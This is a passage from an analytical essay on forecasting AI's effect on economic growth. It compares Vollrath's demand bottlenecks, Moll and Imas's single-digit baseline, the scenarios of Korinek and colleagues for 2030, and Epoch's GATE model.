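Outsiders have had difficulty too, even with unusual access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, so readers can't use it to estimate f_S themselves.

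A company could measure f_S more directly by doubling the number of copies working on a set of software problems while keeping the people and the computing power for experiments the same. If f_S is 0.26, research effort should rise by about 20 percent, before any loss to duplication. Ho and Whitfill propose a similar experiment for computing power, in which researchers are randomly assigned budgets of different sizes. They warn that testing new methods at the scale of the largest AI models takes as much computing power as training one, which very few organisations can afford.

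## From model conditions to forecasts of measured output

Even a company that knew f_S exactly could not use it to calculate next decade's GDP. The conditions for acceleration describe digital labour and technology, but GDP, the value of the goods and services an economy produces, depends on what people want to buy. A forecast for a particular date also depends on how soon firms buy digital workers and reorganise around them.

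### How GDP treats a product that becomes cheap

Statisticians calculate GDP growth roughly by averaging the growth of all products, weighting each by its share of spending. If a product becomes very cheap and people spend less on it, its weight in the average falls, even if they use more of it than ever.

The economist Dietrich Vollrath emphasised this effect in his review of Davidson's report on explosive growth. In his example, productivity grows by 50 percent a year for product A and 10 percent for product B, so A becomes cheaper relative to B. If people want some of both and neither can easily replace the other, total spending on A falls, and overall productivity growth drops towards 10 percent.

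Vollrath doesn't say how quickly this would happen. The table assumes that people start by spending equally on both products and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5.

| Year | Share of spending on A | Overall productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 30 percent |
| 5 | 32 percent | 23 percent |
| 10 | 17 percent | 17 percent |
| 20 | 4 percent | 12 percent |

Faster progress in A makes A's weight fall sooner. If productivity doubled every year in A and never improved in B, overall growth would fall towards zero. With the same elasticity, overall productivity would never rise more than fourfold, however productive A became.

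Something like this has happened to farming. Ben Jones, who also reviewed Davidson's report, cites a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. Yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of American GDP to a couple of percent, so even very rapid progress in farming now adds little to overall growth.

Some products improve slowly because buyers want them that way, though the mathematics is the same as for weak links in production. Vollrath doesn't want a restaurant meal with his wife to be faster or more efficient. He predicts that as other things get cheaper, more people will make things by hand for customers who value the inefficiency. Digital workers would not remove this kind of bottleneck, even if they could do every task.

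More machines may also fail to produce more of what people want. Ben Jones points out that self-driving cars would automate driving, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster and could cause traffic jams. Faster travel would need a new kind of vehicle.

Vollrath sees three ways around the problem. AI might improve every product quickly, and then growth would fall only to the rate of the slowest one. Products might be better substitutes than he thinks, so people would buy far more of whatever became cheap. Or AI might keep inventing new kinds of product that attract spending. He considers the first "truly unbelievable" if it means exactly equal progress everywhere, but explosive growth requires only fast progress in whatever people still spend most of their money on.

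### Explosive productivity and explosive output

Assuming AI could replace people in every task, Vollrath put the chance of explosive productivity growth at about 20 percent and of explosive output growth near zero. Davidson gave roughly 60 percent for nearly the same question about output. He started with an 80 percent chance that robots able to replace workers would tend to cause explosive growth, then reduced that by a quarter to allow for unanticipated bottlenecks. He had done very little research on those bottlenecks, and said he would have chosen about 75 percent if he had picked the final number directly.

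One of Vollrath's reasons is that people work less as they get richer. If productivity grew by 30 percent a year and only a third of that reached wages, pay would still double about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would earn about four times as much by 35, and might retire. If people supplied less labour and capital each year, output might not grow at all. (A 23 percent fall in both would cancel a 30 percent rise in productivity.)

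This reason is weak in an economy of digital workers. Davidson replied that if machines produced the goods, people could stop working without reducing output. Vollrath accepted that the AK model, in which capital alone produces output, will probably be right eventually. But he thought people might then choose to own fewer machines, asking, "How many robot servants can one family use?"

Their disagreement is therefore about how much more people would want. Davidson pointed out that average income worldwide was about a sixth of the American average, so if poor countries just caught up, world output would rise sixfold, which would take about seven years at 30 percent growth. Vollrath agreed this was a good answer, and that the effects of demand might be small while billions of people were still buying basic goods.

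Vollrath was less impressed by Davidson's suggestion that everyone could go on to live like today's rich. Jeff Bezos doesn't own thousands of times as many refrigerators as other people. He reinvests most of his income, and Vollrath suspects that much of what he does buy takes a lot of labour, like a suit made from hand-spun yarn.

By contrast, a country that wants to be militarily stronger than its rivals may spend more on weapons when AI makes them cheaper, because its rivals can buy more too. Vollrath agreed that spending would then shift towards the fast-improving product, which speeds up measured growth. He also accepted that people may always want better health, so they might keep building digital researchers to look for treatments long after they had enough robot servants.

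Vollrath expected demand to stop productivity growth eventually, but he allowed that this might not happen until productivity reached 100 or 1,000 times today's level. That is hard to reconcile with a near-zero chance of explosive output. Davidson counts growth as explosive if it stays above 30 percent a year for more than ten years, which requires output to rise about 14-fold. For the chance to be near zero, demand would have to slow growth long before productivity reached those levels.

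Paul Gaggl, another reviewer, similarly calculated that at 30 percent growth, average income worldwide would take about 46 years to reach $4 billion, roughly what Bill Gates's fortune gained in one year. Gaggl found explosive growth conceivable for a few decades, but wasn't sure what people would want from further growth after that.

### Who buys the output when wages fall

People may want more goods and services but be unable to pay for them. If digital workers push wages down, most people may have less to spend just as the economy becomes able to produce more. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas examines models in which automation raises an economy's potential output but reduces its actual output. Whether demand collapses in this way depends largely on people's preferences.

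Output can also fall because people save less. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which falling wages reduce saving, so the economy accumulates less capital. People who already own capital gain from automation, but later generations end up poorer.

Falling wages don't have to reduce total spending, because the income that workers lose goes to the owners of machines. If the owners invest most of it, the economy builds more machines and may grow faster, as in the AK model. GDP includes investment, so an economy can grow quickly for a while by building chips and power stations. But firms will stop expanding if they expect nobody to buy what the new machines produce. Growth therefore depends partly on who owns the machines and what the owners want, as inequality does. The usual growth models leave out much of this because they assume that a fixed share of output is invested.

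### A capabilities explosion with single-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding. They also accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, and say a slightly extended Solow model can produce it. But they think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this isn't a forecast.

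Moll and Imas are responding to people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year, but in the words they quote, Douglas doesn't say how long a doubling would take. Two doublings in a decade would require growth of only about 15 percent a year.

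#### Thinking in levels

Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. If income doubles in 15 years, it grows by 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas expect most people who think this way to arrive at lower growth rates.

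This is a useful check on casual predictions, but it doesn't rule out double-digit growth. The 4.7 percent is an average over 15 years. If growth stays at 2 percent for ten years while firms learn to use AI, and income still doubles by year 15, growth must average 10.4 percent over the last five years. Moll and Imas note that a slow start requires faster growth later to reach the same level. Someone could therefore accept their 4 to 5 percent as an average and still expect double-digit growth before 2041.

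#### Five assumptions

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they say must all hold for double-digit growth:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and makes technology grow explosively.

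The second is Vollrath's point about demand. Moll and Imas say that spending could shift away from automated products to things such as scarce physical inputs and "relational goods."

Double-digit growth doesn't require all five assumptions. The AK model can produce it with constant technology, so the fifth isn't necessary. The fourth doesn't have to hold completely either, since an economy could lose some output to cyberattacks every year and still grow by more than 10 percent.

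The assumptions are also related, because cheap and capable digital workers would encourage firms to automate, invest and do more research at once. If each of the five had a 50 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 3 percent. Since they are related, the true chance could be much higher. The first three assumptions matter most, and the first depends mainly on time.

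#### Why adoption takes time

Electricity took about 50 years to spread, according to *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, an essay from the American think tank AEI. It began to power industry in the 1890s, overtook steam around 1920 and completed the transition in the 1940s.

The length of the delay has a large effect on growth. Suppose a technology raises output by half once everyone uses it. It adds about 0.8 percent a year to growth if it takes 50 years to spread, and more than 8 percent a year if it takes five. In both cases the extra growth ends once everyone uses the technology. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) say the light bulb raised productivity permanently but productivity growth only temporarily.

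Digital workers could spread faster than electricity did because many firms can use them through computers they already have, but the supporting infrastructure is slower to build. IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) cites estimates that data centres worldwide may need $6.7 trillion in investment by 2030, and warns that energy shortages could delay the spread of AI.

Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet tests only the most extreme predictions. Growth of 12 percent in 2032 would contradict their main argument, but it would not make them lose the bet.

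### Scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) calculates year-by-year results for the US economy between 2026 and 2030. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. NPR describes Korinek as Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the*, 2026), and Axios describes McCrory as an Anthropic economist (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). The paper presents its conclusions as the economists' own views, not necessarily the company's.

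The model divides work into tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. It assumes no advances in robotics, and AI can affect only cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers. When AI takes over part of this work, some workers lose their jobs and need time to find work elsewhere.

In each scenario, the gain in TFP is roughly the product of four numbers: labour's share of income, the share of tasks within AI's reach, the share of that work for which people actually use AI, and the gain in productivity when they do (as a logarithm). For the middle scenario, this gives

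0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent by 2030. GDP rises by more than TFP, because firms also buy capital to do the automated work.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumed* | | | |
| Tasks within AI's reach | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain when people use AI | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
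| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| *Calculated* | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32 percent |
| GDP growth | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Labour's share of income | 59 percent | 56 percent | 45 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

Without AI, GDP in the model would grow by 2 percent a year. AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth in the modest scenario and more than 13 points in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

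The model's starting values are estimates from data, while its values for 2030 are assumptions. An estimated 14 percent of the economy's tasks were within AI's reach in mid-2026, based on records of how people use Claude at work. People used AI for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all tasks, according to estimates from surveys of firms. The model does not explain how AI becomes more capable, so the growth rates follow from the scenarios and are not evidence for them.

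Anthropic benefits if people believe that AI will transform the economy, which is a reason to examine the assumptions closely. Readers can replace them with their own in *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's interactive version of the model. The economists also surveyed 10,980 American adults and entered their expectations into the model. The median answers gave results close to the substantial scenario, but opinions differed widely. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to save at least half.

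#### Where the capital would come from

The extreme scenario needs very large investment. By 2030, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. The model starts with capital worth about three and a half years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth nearly two years of GDP, or roughly $60 trillion. That is about nine times the $6.7 trillion that the IMF article gives for data centres worldwide.

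The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the model assumes capital loses 5 percent of its value each year, whereas chips lose perhaps 30 percent. Chips must therefore earn more per dollar while they last, so about a third as much capital could do the same work. That would still be around three times the figure for data centres, and firms would have to replace the chips every few years.

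Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They argue that most of it would be computing equipment, which firms can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. Under this assumption, GDP in their extreme scenario would be 43 percent above its path without AI if there were no unemployment. If the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, the gain would be 29 percent.

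Nearly all the gain in the extreme scenario goes to the owners of capital. Their income is 81 percent higher than it would be without AI, while total labour income is almost unchanged. The model leaves out the possibility that displaced workers spend less and firms then cut production further, so it does not test whether people would buy all the output. It also omits financial crises and most of the value of using AI at home, which GDP largely excludes.

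#### Fast growth without an intelligence explosion

Research contributes almost nothing to these results. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. The research budget is a share of GDP, so it rises by about a third. With returns to research of 0.35, that increase eventually adds about 10 percent to the stock of ideas, but most of the gain takes decades to arrive.

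The model also leaves out any effect of research on automation, so it cannot produce the runaway growth in the innovation-network model that Korinek built with Davidson and others. The economists regard their research effect as a likely lower bound.

The economy in the extreme scenario meets no condition for lasting acceleration. It grows by 15 percent because firms hand a large amount of existing work to machines within a few years. This source of growth eventually runs out because AI can never take over more than the 62 percent of tasks that are in cognitive jobs.

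The extreme scenario is closer to Moll and Imas's baseline than the growth rates suggest. If the same 32 percent gain in GDP took 15 years, it would add about 1.9 percent a year, and growth would average just under 4 percent. The two forecasts could therefore imply the same eventual effect of AI on output and differ only in its timing.

### Why the forecasts differ

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports results from GATE, a model that links investment in computing power, automation and economic growth. With the model's default settings, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to automate about 50 to 70 percent of those tasks.

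AI also performs 30 percent of tasks in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, but growth there is 15 percent. Growth also depends on how quickly AI's share of tasks rises and on the amount of capital per machine. In GATE, higher output can pay for more computing power, which automates more tasks, while the Anthropic economists fix the path of automation in advance.

| Forecast | Growth | Assumption that matters most |
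|---|---|---|
| Vollrath, if AI can do every task | Output growth almost certainly not explosive | People increasingly want products that improve slowly |
| Moll and Imas, next 10 to 15 years | 4 to 5 percent as a baseline | Automation and investment spread slowly |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | 2.4 percent in 2030 | AI does 4 percent of tasks |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15.4 percent in 2030 | AI does 30 percent of tasks, and capital arrives quickly |
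| Epoch AI, GATE | Above 20 percent once AI does 30 percent of tasks | Output pays for computing power that automates more tasks |

Other published figures vary just as much. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, reports that the investment firm ARK Invest considers growth of 7 percent plausible, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year over the next few years.

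*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI would progress. This suggests that the dispute is not, as people often describe it, between technologists who expect AI to become very capable and economists who doubt it.

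The median respondent in every group, including the AI companies' employees, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but GDP growth of only 2.5 percent a year. Moll and Imas say that AI insiders often predict double-digit growth, and they cite several such predictions. The survey suggests that the insiders who make these predictions in public are more optimistic than their typical colleague, or at least were when the survey took place. The survey appeared in March 2026, before AI solved several famous problems in mathematics.

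Data on how much work firms hand to AI would be more informative than further breakthroughs of that kind, which would not settle the argument because Moll and Imas already expect them. In all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, the share of tasks done by AI starts at 1.4 percent in mid-2026. By mid-2028, it reaches about 3 percent in the modest scenario, 5 percent in the substantial one and 12 percent in the extreme one. Well before 2030, surveys of firms could therefore show which scenario the economy is closest to, but they would have to measure how much work AI does, not just how many firms use it.
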